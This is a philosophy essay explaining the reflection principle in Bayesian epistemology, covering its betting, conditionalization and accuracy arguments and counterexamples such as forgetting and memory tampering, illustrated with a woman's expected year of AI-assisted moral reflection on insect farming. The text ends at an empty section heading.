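# The Reflection Principle and Deferring Now to Expected Future Moral Judgments

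## What the reflection principle says

Under the reflection principle, a proposed rule of rational belief, a person's current opinion on a question should agree with the opinion she expects to hold later. Someone breaks the rule if she now thinks a storm unlikely but is sure she will think it likely by morning. The statistician Michael Goldstein published an equivalent rule about expectations in 1983. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen reached the principle independently, stated it under its present name in 1984, and generalised it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995).

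Most of the standard examples concern matters of fact, such as the weather or a coin toss. But people also have some idea of what they would conclude about moral questions after long thought, and they often have to act before they have done that thinking. Working out how much this forecast should influence them now requires four ideas from probability theory.

### Credence, conditional credence, conditionalization and expectation

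A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, running from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A man with credence 0.4 that it will rain this afternoon thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rules for credences at a single time. List possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out: the credences in them must not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. The man's credences about this afternoon might look like this:

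| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dark sky at noon | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clear sky at noon | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. It equals the credence in both claims together divided by the credence in the claim supposed. The man's credence in rain is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, on the supposition that the sky is dark at noon, and 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, on the supposition that it is clear. In *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, the physicists Fuchs and Schack (2018) express the same idea as a price. The man would regard 60 cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, provided that the seller refunds the 60 cents if the sky is clear.

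He holds both of these conditional credences in the morning, before he looks up. Conditionalization is the rule that when he learns E and nothing more, his new credence in A should equal his old credence in A given E. If he sees a dark sky, he sets the bottom row of the table to zero and scales up the top row so that it sums to 1, which gives him credence 0.6 in rain.

The expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A fair die has an expected roll of 3.5, though no face shows that number. "Value" here means only the number the quantity takes, and van Fraassen warns against reading any preference into it. A person's future credence is also a quantity, so it has an expectation. In the morning the man gives probability 0.5 to ending up with a credence in rain of 0.6 and 0.5 to ending up with one of 0.2. His expected future credence is therefore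 0.4, which is the credence he already has.

### Reflection, its expectation form, and General Reflection

Let P0 stand for a person's credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time. Van Fraassen's principle of 1984, from here on simply Reflection, is:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r

Under the reflection principle, a person's credence in A, supposing that she will later have credence r in A, should be r. In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), the philosopher Briggs describes a person who satisfies this as treating her future self as an expert. The man with the weather table does this, because supposing that by noon his credence in rain will be 0.6, his credence in rain is 0.6.

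Both sides of the equation concern what the person thinks today, so Reflection does not govern how she must change her mind later. Fuchs and Schack illustrate this with a physicist who measures 4,000 photons and records each result as a zero or a one. He finds about as many of each, so if he conditionalizes his original credences on these results, he should bet on the next digit at close to even odds. Then he notices that his string matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he now puts 0.99 on the next digit matching as well. He has departed from conditionalization, but he has not broken Reflection, because at the outset he had no belief that he would change his mind in this way.

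The expectation form of the principle follows from Reflection in two steps. Suppose that the person is sure she will have some exact credence in A at the later time, though not which. The ordinary rules of probability let her split her present credence according to where she might end up:

P0(A) = Σ P0(P1(A) = r) × P0(A | P1(A) = r)

The sum runs over every credence r that she thinks she may come to have. Reflection allows her to put r in place of the last factor, which leaves:

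P0(A) = Σ P0(P1(A) = r) × r

The right-hand side is the person's expected future credence, so if she satisfies Reflection, her present credence equals it. If she is certain what her future credence will be, she should already have that credence.

Van Fraassen wanted a version of the principle that would also apply to people whose opinions are not exact numbers. His example is a weather forecaster who says "80%" to mean something like 80% give or take five. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. Overnight he will revise this figure using rules written in a manual. Suppose the rules imply that his eight o'clock forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. Then his procedure is flawed, and we can tell this without waiting for the weather. General Reflection rules out such cases by requiring a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions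 she thinks she may later hold.

### The insect-farming case

A woman has credence 0.30 that farming insects for food is wrong. She plans to spend a year on AI-assisted reflection about it, meaning extended thought in which an AI system supplies her with arguments, information and criticism. She knows something of her own leanings and of the arguments to come, and she expects to finish the year in one of two places. With probability 0.55 she will have credence 0.9 that insect farming is wrong, and with probability 0.45 she will have credence 0.1. Her expected future credence is therefore

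0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.495 + 0.045 = 0.54

Her present credence is 0.24 lower than this, so she violates the expectation form. Since Reflection implies the expectation form, she also violates Reflection.

Her credence that insect farming is wrong is 0.30, so her credence that it is wrong and that she will end at 0.9 cannot exceed 0.30. Since her credence that she will end at 0.9 is 0.55, her credence that insect farming is wrong, given that she ends at 0.9, is at most 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. Reflection requires this conditional credence to be 0.9. Whether or not she has noticed, she is already heavily discounting the verdict she thinks she is more likely to reach.

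She passes the range test if she applies it only to the claim about insects, because 0.30 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. For a single claim and exact credences, Reflection is the strongest of the three versions and the range form the weakest. Reflection implies the expectation form, which implies the range form because an average always lies between the largest and smallest of the numbers averaged. Neither implication holds in reverse. The woman's case shows that the range form can hold where the expectation form fails. The expectation form can also hold where Reflection fails. Suppose her present credence were 0.54 and she believed that the outcome of her year of reflection would be unrelated to the truth. Her present credence would then match her expected future credence, but if she supposes that she will end at 0.9, she would still put the claim at 0.54, which violates Reflection.

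This ranking holds only while the range test covers one claim at a time. Van Fraassen intends General Reflection to govern a person's expectations for quantities as well as her credences in claims, and read that way it is strong enough to yield Reflection itself. His proof uses an artificial quantity, which he calls q. Here is how it works for the woman's possible credence of 0.9:

- If she ends the year anywhere other than 0.9, q is 0.
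- If she ends at 0.9 and insect farming is wrong, q is 0.1.
- If she ends at 0.9 and insect farming is not wrong, q is −0.9.

Assume that she will know her own credence when the year is over. If she has ended at 0.1, she will be sure that q is 0. If she has ended at 0.9, her expectation for q will be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0. The range of her possible future expectations therefore contains only 0, and General Reflection requires her to expect 0 today. She can do so only if her present credence that insect farming is wrong, supposing that she ends at 0.9, is exactly 0.9. But her present credence that insect farming is wrong is 0.30, which makes her expectation for q −0.195 at best, so she violates the full version of General Reflection.

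The relation between these principles and conditionalization is less settled. Van Fraassen holds that anyone who changes her mind only by conditionalization automatically satisfies General Reflection, and the example of the man with the weather table seems to support him. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither Reflection nor conditionalization entails the other, and that attempts to connect them depend on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds. The man was sure in the morning that he would conditionalize, which is an assumption about self-knowledge that many people could not make.

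### A mismatch does not dictate its own repair

The woman can satisfy the principle by changing her present credence, her forecast, or both. She could raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.54, the value she expects to hold later. She could instead keep it at 0.30 and revise the forecast. If she still thinks that she will end at either 0.9 or 0.1, agreement then requires her to lower the probability of ending at 0.9 from 0.55 to 0.25. Perhaps she has been overrating her openness to persuasion. If she changes both, she could, for example, adopt a present credence of 0.40 and give the higher figure a probability of 0.375.

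Her remaining option is to leave both numbers alone and explain why the later belief would be untrustworthy. For example, the AI system might favour one side, or a year of argument might wear her down without informing her. By the arithmetic above, her explanation has to show why a credence of 0.9, reached after a year's thought, merits no more than about 0.55 from her now. Even with such an explanation, she would still violate Reflection as van Fraassen stated it in 1984. She would be claiming that the principle, or at least its unqualified version, should not bind her here. Whether that claim is ever right depends on the arguments for the principle and on how one corrects a forecast for expected distortion.

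Fuchs and Schack treat the principle as a way to detect incoherence, and they say explicitly that it doesn't determine which repair to choose. Their example is a man who knows that he will get drunk this evening. While sober, he puts the chance of an accident if he drives home drunk at one in a hundred, but he knows that once drunk he will put it at one in a million. It would be absurd for him to adopt the drunken estimate while sober. He can remove the mismatch by deciding not to drink, or he can leave it in place and give his car keys to a friend so that he can't act on the drunken estimate. Briggs would not call him incoherent, because on Briggs's account violations of Reflection reveal self-doubt, which is a lesser failing.

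Copying is sometimes reasonable, though. Fuchs and Schack think it can be useful and legitimate to take the later credences as given and work out the present one from them, and they do this when they calculate probabilities for the second of two quantum measurements. It is reasonable there because the physicist has no doubts about how she will update on the first result. The woman has to ask whether she can be as sure of how she will update during her year with the AI system.

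### Three things that "deferring now" can mean

To defer is to hold a belief because someone else holds it, or because one's later self will, and not because of the reasons for it. Deferring to a forecast of one's own moral judgment can mean adopting the predicted belief, acting on it, or agreeing now to let the later judgment settle the question, and these are easy to confuse.

Suppose the woman is invited to invest her savings in a cricket farm. If she adopts the foreseen belief, her credence that insect farming is wrong rises today from 0.30 to 0.54. (As with the die's 3.5, she does not expect to hold this exact credence at the end of the year.) If she only acts on the foreseen belief, her credence stays at 0.30 but she declines the investment, as she would if it were 0.54. If she authorises the later judgment, she sets the money aside for a year and resolves to do whatever she then thinks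 is right. She can have good reason to wait even if she cannot guess what she will conclude, provided she thinks she will judge better then.

Authorising a later opinion to settle a decision means waiting for that opinion, and sometimes there isn't time. Van Fraassen says he would normally wait for the morning forecast before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. When he cannot wait, he uses the evening forecast, because it is normally the best available estimate of what the morning forecast will be. He then acts on an estimate of the later opinion instead of leaving the decision to it.

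A person can also foresee a future opinion without deferring to it at all. Ulysses expects that he will want to steer for the rocks when he hears the Sirens. He does not adopt that opinion in advance or set his course by it, and he has his men tie him to the mast so that he cannot act on it when it comes. Most forecasts of one's own judgment deserve more trust than this, but less than full trust. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) distinguishes experts, to whom people should defer entirely, from friends and other advisors, whose opinions should carry less than full authority, and he places a person's own future self among the advisors.

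## Why present belief should match expected future belief

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a betting argument. Someone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets that each seem fair to her at the time but together guarantee that she loses money. By 1995 he no longer wanted to rest the principle on bets. Several other arguments now support it, but they differ in how much they prove, and some support only the range form.

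### A sure loss from fair bets

Van Fraassen explains the mechanism with trades before he turns to bets. A boy called Pierino values one block at three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. Today he trades three marbles for one block. A year later he buys the three marbles back for nine blocks. He ends up with as many marbles as he started with and eight fewer blocks, although he was indifferent to each trade when he made it and knew in advance that he would be. Having the extra block to play with for a year does not make up for the loss. If it did, he would have preferred the first trade to keeping his marbles, and the story stipulates that he was indifferent.

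Someone with credence 0.4 in rain regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she is sure that her credence tomorrow will be at most 0.2, a bookie can sell her the ticket today for 40 cents and buy it back tomorrow for 20 cents or less. She loses at least 20 cents whether or not it rains. This trick works only against someone whose present credence lies outside the range of credences she may later have. To exploit someone whose credence lies inside that range, the bookie must also bet with her about her own future credence.

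A Dutch strategy is a series of bets over time, each fair by the person's credences when the bookie offers it, that together guarantee a loss. Take a gambler who bets on the weather. Supposing that his credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.5, his credence in rain today is only 0.25, where Reflection requires 0.5. He thinks there is a 0.20 probability that he will have that credence tomorrow. A bookie who knows these figures can follow the general recipe that Briggs sets out. With a stake of $40, she makes him three offers:

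- **A conditional ticket, today.** She pays him $10, and he must pay her $40 if it rains. If his credence tomorrow is anything other than 0.5, they cancel the deal and he returns the $10.
- **A side bet, today.** She pays him $8 if his credence tomorrow is 0.5, and he pays her $2 if it is not.
- **A second ticket, tomorrow, only if his credence is then 0.5.** He pays her $20, and she must pay him $40 if it rains.

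He has no reason to refuse any of them. On the supposition that matters for the conditional ticket, he thinks the chance of rain is a quarter, and $10 is a quarter of $40. In the side bet, a 20% chance of winning $8 balances an 80% chance of losing $2. By the time he receives the last offer he thinks rain as likely as not, so $20 is the right price. His gains and losses are:

| | Conditional ticket | Side bet | Second ticket | Total |
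|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.5 tomorrow, rain | −$30 | +$8 | +$20 | −$2 |
| Credence 0.5 tomorrow, no rain | +$10 | +$8 | −$20 | −$2 |
| Any other credence tomorrow | $0 | −$2 | no offer | −$2 |

If his credence becomes 0.5, he pays $20 to get out of an obligation that he took on for $10. The side bet spreads that $10 loss over all the outcomes, so he loses $2 in each. For each dollar of the stake, he loses d(r − n), where r is the later credence, n is his present credence in rain given that he will have that later credence, and d is the probability that he will have it. Here the total loss is 0.20 × 0.25 × $40 = $2. If n were greater than r, the bookie would take the other side of every bet.

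The woman in the insect-farming case does worse. She gives probability 0.55 to ending at 0.9, and her present credence, supposing she ends there, is at most about 0.55. The formula gives a loss of at least 19.5 cents on the dollar. Nobody could settle a bet on whether insect farming is wrong, but defenders of the argument don't need a real bet. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, treat the bookie as a fiction that stands for the decisions a person might face, in the worst case. The problem would be that the woman's present attitudes commit her to a loss she can foresee. Whether such a loss would show that she is irrational is disputed, and some of the other arguments avoid the question.

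### The derivation from conditionalization

Suppose that a person will change her mind only by conditionalization. Let E1 to En be the things she might learn between now and some later time, described so that exactly one of them will turn out to be the whole of what she learns. Mathematicians call such a list a partition. If she learns Ei, her later credence in A will be P0(A | Ei). The ordinary rules of probability already tell her that:

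P0(A) = Σ P0(Ei) × P0(A | Ei)

Her present credence in A is the average of her possible later credences, weighted by the probability she now gives to each piece of evidence that would produce them. It is therefore her expected future credence, and so falls within the range of her possible later ones, which is the result van Fraassen draws. To derive Reflection itself, we take the pieces of evidence that would each bring her credence in A to r. Her credence in A, given that one of these is true, is an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is r.

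The proof explains why nobody can expect evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. If a dark sky would make the man with the weather table more confident of rain, a clear sky must make him less confident, and the two changes, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. The same holds for arguments if they work like evidence. The woman expects a year of argument to raise her credence by 0.24 on average. If she expects this rise because she believes there are good arguments against insect farming, that belief is already a reason to be more confident today.

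Weisberg objects, in Briggs's summary, that the derivation conflates the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach. Suppose the man with the weather table will respond correctly to what he sees, moving to 0.6 if the sky is dark and 0.2 if it is clear, but wrongly believes that dark skies make him gloomy and that he will jump to 0.9. The credences he might actually reach average 0.4, which is his present credence, but the ones he expects average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. He therefore violates Reflection even though he conditionalizes correctly. I think this objection succeeds against the claim that conditionalization alone is enough to guarantee Reflection.

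A person's present belief should match her expected future belief if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs's Qualified Reflection principle includes this condition.

The derivation also assumes that the person can list in advance what she might learn. She cannot do this for a year of moral argument, because she would spend the year finding arguments she does not yet know. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) offers a defence that does not need such a list. He concludes that a person's possible changes of credence could be conditionalization within some larger space of possibilities, which may include evidence she cannot yet describe, if and only if her present credences are a weighted average of her possible later ones. When there are several sets of possible later credences, this must hold for each set. So if her possible later credences in a claim all lie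 below 0.2, she cannot now have credence 0.5 and regard the coming change as learning, whatever the evidence.

In the insect-farming case, evidence could meet this condition by moving the woman from 0.30 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, because the average weighted by those probabilities is 0.30. But she gives herself a probability of 0.55 of ending at 0.9. If she keeps both her credence and her forecast, she has to think that something other than learning will produce part of the movement she expects.

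### The forecaster's manual

Van Fraassen imagines a weather forecaster whose evening forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, but whose manual guarantees a figure below 20% by morning. He asks whether anyone who follows such a manual could be good at the job. He could have designed bets to take the forecaster's money, but deliberately chose not to.

To show why not, he imagines a cruder forecaster who announces rain when its probability is above two thirds, no rain when it is below one third, and "some chance of rain" otherwise. This forecaster does well if his definite announcements are usually true and it rains on between one third and two thirds of the days for which he announces "some chance of rain". Now take 100 days for which he announces rain in the evening but only some chance of it the next morning. If it rains on 50 of them, half of his evening announcements were false. If it rains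 on 80, he was too cautious in the mornings. He can't do well both in the evenings and in the mornings, however many of the days are rainy. A competent forecaster could get such a result through bad luck, but here the manual makes it inevitable.

The point also holds for beliefs without probabilities. Suppose a man believes that the winter will be either wet or snowy, but his rules for revising his beliefs will make him rule out "snowy" by December whatever he observes. If the winter is snowy, following his rules will inevitably replace a true belief with a false one. If he thinks a snowy winter is impossible, he should rule it out now.

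These arguments show why van Fraassen came to think betting has only heuristic value. He says that betting arguments rely on a model of decision-making that may be too simple, and that a discussion of how to revise opinions should not have to deal with the complications of another subject. He now describes a violation of Reflection as a symptom that the person cannot regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her mind.

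That diagnosis fits the forecaster well because he wrote the manual and can rewrite it. It less obviously fits someone who expects to change for reasons outside her control. The forecaster's case is also evidence only against opinions outside the foreseen range, and the woman's 0.30 is inside her range.

### Accuracy by the standards of the later opinion

The forecaster's 0.5 is also needlessly far from the opinion he will end up with. If every figure he might give in the morning is below 0.2, moving to 0.2 now would bring him closer to whichever one he gives, and he doesn't need to know which it will be.

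Closeness matters because of how we score accuracy. A common measure is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A credence of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. A credence of 0.2 receives 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Suppose the forecaster's credence in the morning is 0.1. He will then expect 0.2 to receive a penalty of 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10. In general, someone with credence r expects a credence of x to receive a penalty of r(1 − r) + (x − r)², and so always expects the closer of two credences to be more accurate. The forecaster therefore knows in the evening that by morning he will think 0.2 a better estimate than 0.5.

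This gives the range form. The expectation form follows if we also assume that a person should choose the credence with the smallest expected squared distance from her later one. That credence is always her expected future credence. For the woman, this is 0.54, which has an expected squared distance of about 0.158, compared with about 0.216 for her actual credence of 0.30.

But a person has reason to move closer to a later opinion only if she endorses it. Someone who expects a drug to convince her that she can fly has no reason to start believing it now. The accuracy argument applies to the woman only once she has decided, on other grounds, that the two opinions she might reach are worth moving toward.

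### Incoherence or self-doubt

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the betting argument for Reflection fallacious. According to Briggs, Maher objects that a person who foresees the whole series of bets will turn down the first ones. Briggs thinks that Brian Skyrms answered this objection in 1993. Refusing to bet would protect the gambler's money, but it would not change the credences that made each bet look fair.

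Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, raises a more fundamental objection. A Dutch strategy against someone's credences at a single time shows that her beliefs at that time conflict with each other. The strategy against the gambler shows only that what he believes today conflicts with what he may believe tomorrow, and Christensen sees nothing wrong with that, since people change their minds. A bookie could also profit from two friends who disagree about the weather, by buying a ticket from one and selling it to the other at a higher price, but this would not show that either friend was irrational.

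Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves ought to cohere better than two strangers do, because otherwise nobody could plan or complete an inference. The standard of coherence should allow people to change their minds but rule out policies for doing so that make no sense from their present point of view. Briggs thinks conditionalization is about as strict as this standard should be.

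Briggs defends the idea of coherence over time but denies that Reflection is part of it. To explain why, Briggs first distinguishes having contradictory beliefs from suspecting oneself of having them. A woman who believes both that her train leaves at noon and that it does not is incoherent, because no possible world would make both beliefs true. A woman who believes that she holds both beliefs might be perfectly coherent and just wrong about herself. Briggs calls her condition self-doubt.

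To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs holds fixed the bets that a person actually makes and asks how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose in every world. Suppose that the gambler's credence tomorrow turns out to be 0.3, so he has made the first two bets and loses $2. In a world where his credence is 0.5 and it stays dry, the same two bets would put him $18 ahead, with $8 from the side bet and $10 from the conditional ticket. By this suppositional test he is self-doubting, because he suspects, perhaps wrongly, that he will depart from conditionalization.

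The betting argument for conditionalization has almost the same structure, except that the last bet depends on what the person learns. Briggs assumes, following David Lewis, that the person cannot be mistaken about her evidence. The test therefore leaves out every world where that evidence is false. A person who fails to conditionalize loses in every remaining world, so she counts as incoherent.

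Mahtani disputes the test in *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the gambler will know tomorrow what his credence is, perhaps because someone will offer him a bet and he will see how he responds. That knowledge is then part of his evidence. If his credence is 0.3, the test has to leave out the worlds where it is 0.5, including the one where he gained $18. He now loses $2 in every world that counts, so he is incoherent according to the test. But the only change is that he will know his own mind better, and it seems odd that this would make him incoherent.

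Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani. On Briggs's view, a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani thinks this demands too much, and gives the example of someone watching a chess game. A reliable expert tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves, and she could work out which one from the rules. She does so quickly and correctly, but isn't completely sure of her reasoning. Briggs's standard makes her incoherent, which seems a harsh judgment on someone who is only being modest about her chess ability.

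This objection undermines the use of the test to save one betting argument while rejecting the other, but it leaves the difference between incoherence and self-doubt intact. Mahtani concludes that the two arguments succeed or fail together, and that they probably fail. If they do fail, the derivation from conditionalization still holds for people who are certain they will conditionalize, but anyone who uses it to support Reflection will need some other reason to think that people should conditionalize.

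### Knowing one's own later credence

Rescorla defends the distinction between the two betting arguments differently. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2023), he argues that people who violate Reflection do not face a sure loss, once sure loss is properly defined. In the rain example, the bookie has to know whether the gambler's credence is 0.5 before she can decide whether to offer the second ticket, so she needs infallible access to his credences. If she misreads him and withholds the offer, he may end up $18 ahead. The strategy against someone who fails to conditionalize requires no such access, because it depends on what the person has learned.

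In comments on this debate, also from 2023, van Fraassen defends the assumption that people know their own credences. Zollman and Dorst report his point that it would be odd for someone to say that a claim is 40% likely and then add that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is. They reply that this is odd only if we take the first half as a reliable expression of her credence. It stops being odd if she says that she isn't sure what she thinks, and that 40% is her best guess.

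Zollman and Dorst use a coin toss to show how someone who violates Reflection can be made to lose money. A man has credence 0.5 in heads. If the coin lands heads, he will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, he will fail to update and stay at 0.5. His expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, which is higher than his present credence, so he violates Reflection. Today a bookie pays him 50 cents for a ticket that pays her a dollar if the coin lands heads. If he still prices such tickets at 50 cents tomorrow, she sells him two. He loses 50 cents whichever way the coin lands.

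He could protect himself by noticing what he is about to do. He knows that he will name a price of 50 cents tomorrow only if the coin has landed tails, so when he is about to name that price, he should conclude that the coin landed tails. His credence in heads then falls to 0, and he no longer violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst argue that coherent violations of this type are short-lived as long as people can reliably infer their credences from their own actions. A violation can last only if something blurs the connection between what a person believes and what she does. They think this is plausible, since human judgment is noisy, but nobody has yet settled what a fair betting argument against a noisy agent would look like. If the bookie must fix all her offers in advance, she cannot guarantee a profit from a man who does not know his own credence. She can still exploit one who knows it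 but whose opinions are unstable, meaning that he will later take seriously a possibility he now rules out.

Suppose that tomorrow the man will be unable to tell what his credence is. He could still satisfy Reflection by staying at 0.5 even if he learns that the coin landed heads. Zollman and Dorst think this would be worse than violating the principle, because he would be discarding information just to comply with it. They also note that he has every reason to leave his decisions until tomorrow, when he will either know that the coin landed heads or be no worse informed than he is now. He can trust his later self to decide for him without matching his present credence to the one he expects to have.

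This combination is possible only because he will not know his own credence. Huttegger proved in 2014 that people who know their credences both now and later are willing to hand every possible decision to their later selves if and only if they satisfy Reflection. Suppose the woman in the insect-farming case knows her credences in this way and faces a large sacrifice that makes sense only if her credence that insect farming is wrong exceeds 0.7. If she ends her year at 0.9, she will make the sacrifice. But she currently thinks that ending at 0.9 would justify a credence of no more than about 0.55, so she would not want her later self to have that choice. She may still trust her later judgment with other decisions, but not with all of them while she keeps both her present credence and her forecast.

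## When a foreseen belief is no guide to the truth

The woman in the insect-farming case needs a reason to distrust the credence of 0.9 that she may hold at the end of her year. Some reasons are plainly good. Spohn (2023) holds that people should treat their later selves as experts when those selves will be better informed, but he points out that later selves may instead have forgotten things, or be tired, brainwashed, drugged or prejudiced. A drug can make her reason badly, while forgetting may leave her reasoning perfectly well but from less information than she has today.

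### Impaired reasoning

Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a man becomes certain that he will take it this evening. Reflection requires him to be 0.99 confident now that he can fly. But he should keep his present credence, which is close to zero, because taking the drug has no bearing on whether he can fly.

Briggs notes that the drug might either make the man more confident than his evidence warrants or give him false beliefs that would justify his confidence if true, such as a belief that he flew around the garden at lunchtime. Qualified Reflection does not apply to him in either case, because he cannot be certain that he will conditionalize on true evidence.

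In Christensen's other example, a Messiah complex, the person need not expect anything to go wrong. A man thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that he will someday become certain that he is the Messiah. He passes the range test because his present credence of almost zero lies within the range of credences he might later have. But Reflection in its 1984 form requires him to be certain that he is the Messiah, on the supposition that he will one day be certain of it. A sensible person would put that conditional credence close to zero, since delusion is a far likelier cause of such certainty than good evidence. Briggs observes that none of the standard counterexamples requires an actual mishap. A person only has to admit that one might happen, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

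### Lost information

William Talbott's 1991 example involves no bad reasoning. In Briggs's version, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget this but to remember that she eats spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Her later credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1, which will be right given what she will know then. Reflection requires her to adopt that credence now. But her current credence should be close to 1, because she can see the spaghetti and her later self will have forgotten it.

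Halpern (2018) proves in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that General Reflection holds for people who always know what time it is and never forget anything. It can fail when they expect to forget. Someone who has just watched a coin land heads is certain that it did, but if she knows she will have forgotten the result in a year, she also knows her credence in heads will then be 1/2. Conditionalization could never produce this change, because it leaves a credence of 1 unchanged whatever else the person learns.

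Van Fraassen answers Talbott with the example of a croissant he ate for breakfast. In a year, he says, he should have a definite opinion about how many croissants he was eating each week, but no opinion about whether he ate one on any particular day. Having no opinion is compatible with every credence from 0 to 1, so his present confidence falls within that range. This saves General Reflection, but it is a strange description of a forgetful person. If he remembers that he ate croissants on one day in ten, and a friend asks him to bet on a particular Tuesday, the obvious price to offer is a tenth of the payout.

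He also considers that the later opinion may be irrelevant to what he ate, and asks what the point of forming it would be. The opinion could help someone who has forgotten and has nothing better to go on, though it is no use to someone who still remembers.

### Information that cannot be trusted later

In an example Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, monks escort a traveller to Shangri-La and toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, they take her through the mountains. If it lands tails, they take her by sea and then replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and she is now walking through the mountains. When she arrives, she will remember them accurately. But she would have the same memories if she had come by sea, so she expects her credence in having come by the mountains to fall to 1/2.

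Reflection requires her to have that credence already, while she is looking at the mountains, but the sensible credence is 1. Nobody will tamper with her memories, and she won't make a mistake in her reasoning. She can tell which route she is on from what she sees now, but she won't be able to tell later from her memories which one she took.

Halpern says that all of Arntzenius's examples involve either imperfect recall or someone who doesn't know what time it is. On Halpern's definition, a person has perfect recall only if her present state of mind is enough to reconstruct all her earlier ones. The traveller's state of mind on arrival would be the same whichever way she had come, so by this standard she has imperfect recall even though she has forgotten nothing. Her case is then much more like that of the woman eating spaghetti than it first appears.

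Philosophers also dispute whether her credence ought to fall. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that when someone's evidence deteriorates, rationality does not always require her to lower her confidence to match. Doing so would foreseeably make her beliefs less accurate, expose her to a simple Dutch book, and let her manipulate her own evidence to become more confident of things she would like to be true. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that the traveller can choose, before she walks through the gate, how her credences will change. She knows that nothing she learns there will surprise her, and she wants her later beliefs to be accurate, so she should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains.

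If she can carry out this plan, her forecast changes and the conflict with Reflection disappears, but she may not be able to. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, Schwarz describes a version of the story in which the guardians also implant a false belief about the route in anyone who comes by sea, just before she enters. A sea traveller who then kept whatever she last believed would keep a false belief, and this would feel to her exactly like keeping something she had known.

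This dispute affects anyone who expects to forget why she holds a view. Suppose a person works carefully through an argument this spring and foresees that she will be less confident next spring, only because she will have forgotten the details. That foreseen drop in confidence gives her no reason to be less confident today, whether or not Schwarz is right about what she should believe next spring.

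### The small-town scientist

In an example that Briggs adapts from a 1995 paper by Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes he has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. He knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to, so he suspects the same will happen to him. Reflection requires his credence in the hypothesis to be 0.01 on the supposition that it will be 0.01 in three months. The more likely he thinks this is, the lower his present credence should be.

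Briggs holds that the scientist should abandon his hypothesis before the contrary evidence arrives, though many people feel he should wait, since expecting evidence is different from having it. The scientist expects to learn only true things and to respond to them correctly, so he meets both conditions of Qualified Reflection and the principle applies to him.

Some arithmetic makes this verdict easier to accept. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that his credence will fall to 0.01. Even if it would otherwise rise to 1, his expected future credence would be only 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.21. To keep a present credence of 0.9, he can give at most about a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01. He does not yet have the contrary evidence, but the record of other small-town scientists gives him reason to think that evidence like his is usually misleading.

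The scientist could reject the comparison with his colleagues, perhaps because his experiment was much larger than theirs. Briggs points out that Reflection leaves open how far he should generalise from them to himself. It only rules out remaining as confident of the hypothesis as before while concluding that he will probably have good reason to abandon it. Confidence could also help his career, and science might progress faster if individual scientists believed more than their evidence supports. But these practical benefits would not make his hypothesis more likely to be true.

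The verdict would be different if he expected faked data to fool him. Briggs would then treat the case like the version of LSQ in which the drug supplies false beliefs, because the verdict depends on how he will come to change his mind. In the original case, he and the man who will take LSQ both now think the belief they foresee is false, and both might be dismayed at the thought of holding it, but only the man who will take LSQ has a reason to ignore the forecast.

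Disliking a foreseen conclusion is therefore not itself a sign that something will corrupt one's judgment. If the woman in the insect-farming case rejects the 0.9 because she thinks insect farming is probably fine, she is relying on the opinion being examined. She needs an objection to how she would reach the 0.9, and it has to be one she would still make if she expected the year to leave her more comfortable with insect farming.

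The content of a foreseen belief can still suggest how it will be formed. Briggs remarks that a credence of 0.45 in some hard-to-verify scientific hypothesis might well come from reasonable updating, whereas a credence of 1 is more likely to come from overconfidence. Likewise, a man who foresees becoming certain that he can fly should suspect the cause, because almost no evidence he might realistically encounter could justify that certainty. He can judge what the available evidence could support without consulting his wishes. Sometimes he will foresee both good evidence and bad influence, as he would before talking to an eloquent magician or enrolling at a university whose professors think people may choose their beliefs. He will then have to give his later opinion less weight without dismissing it.

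### Disability and integrity

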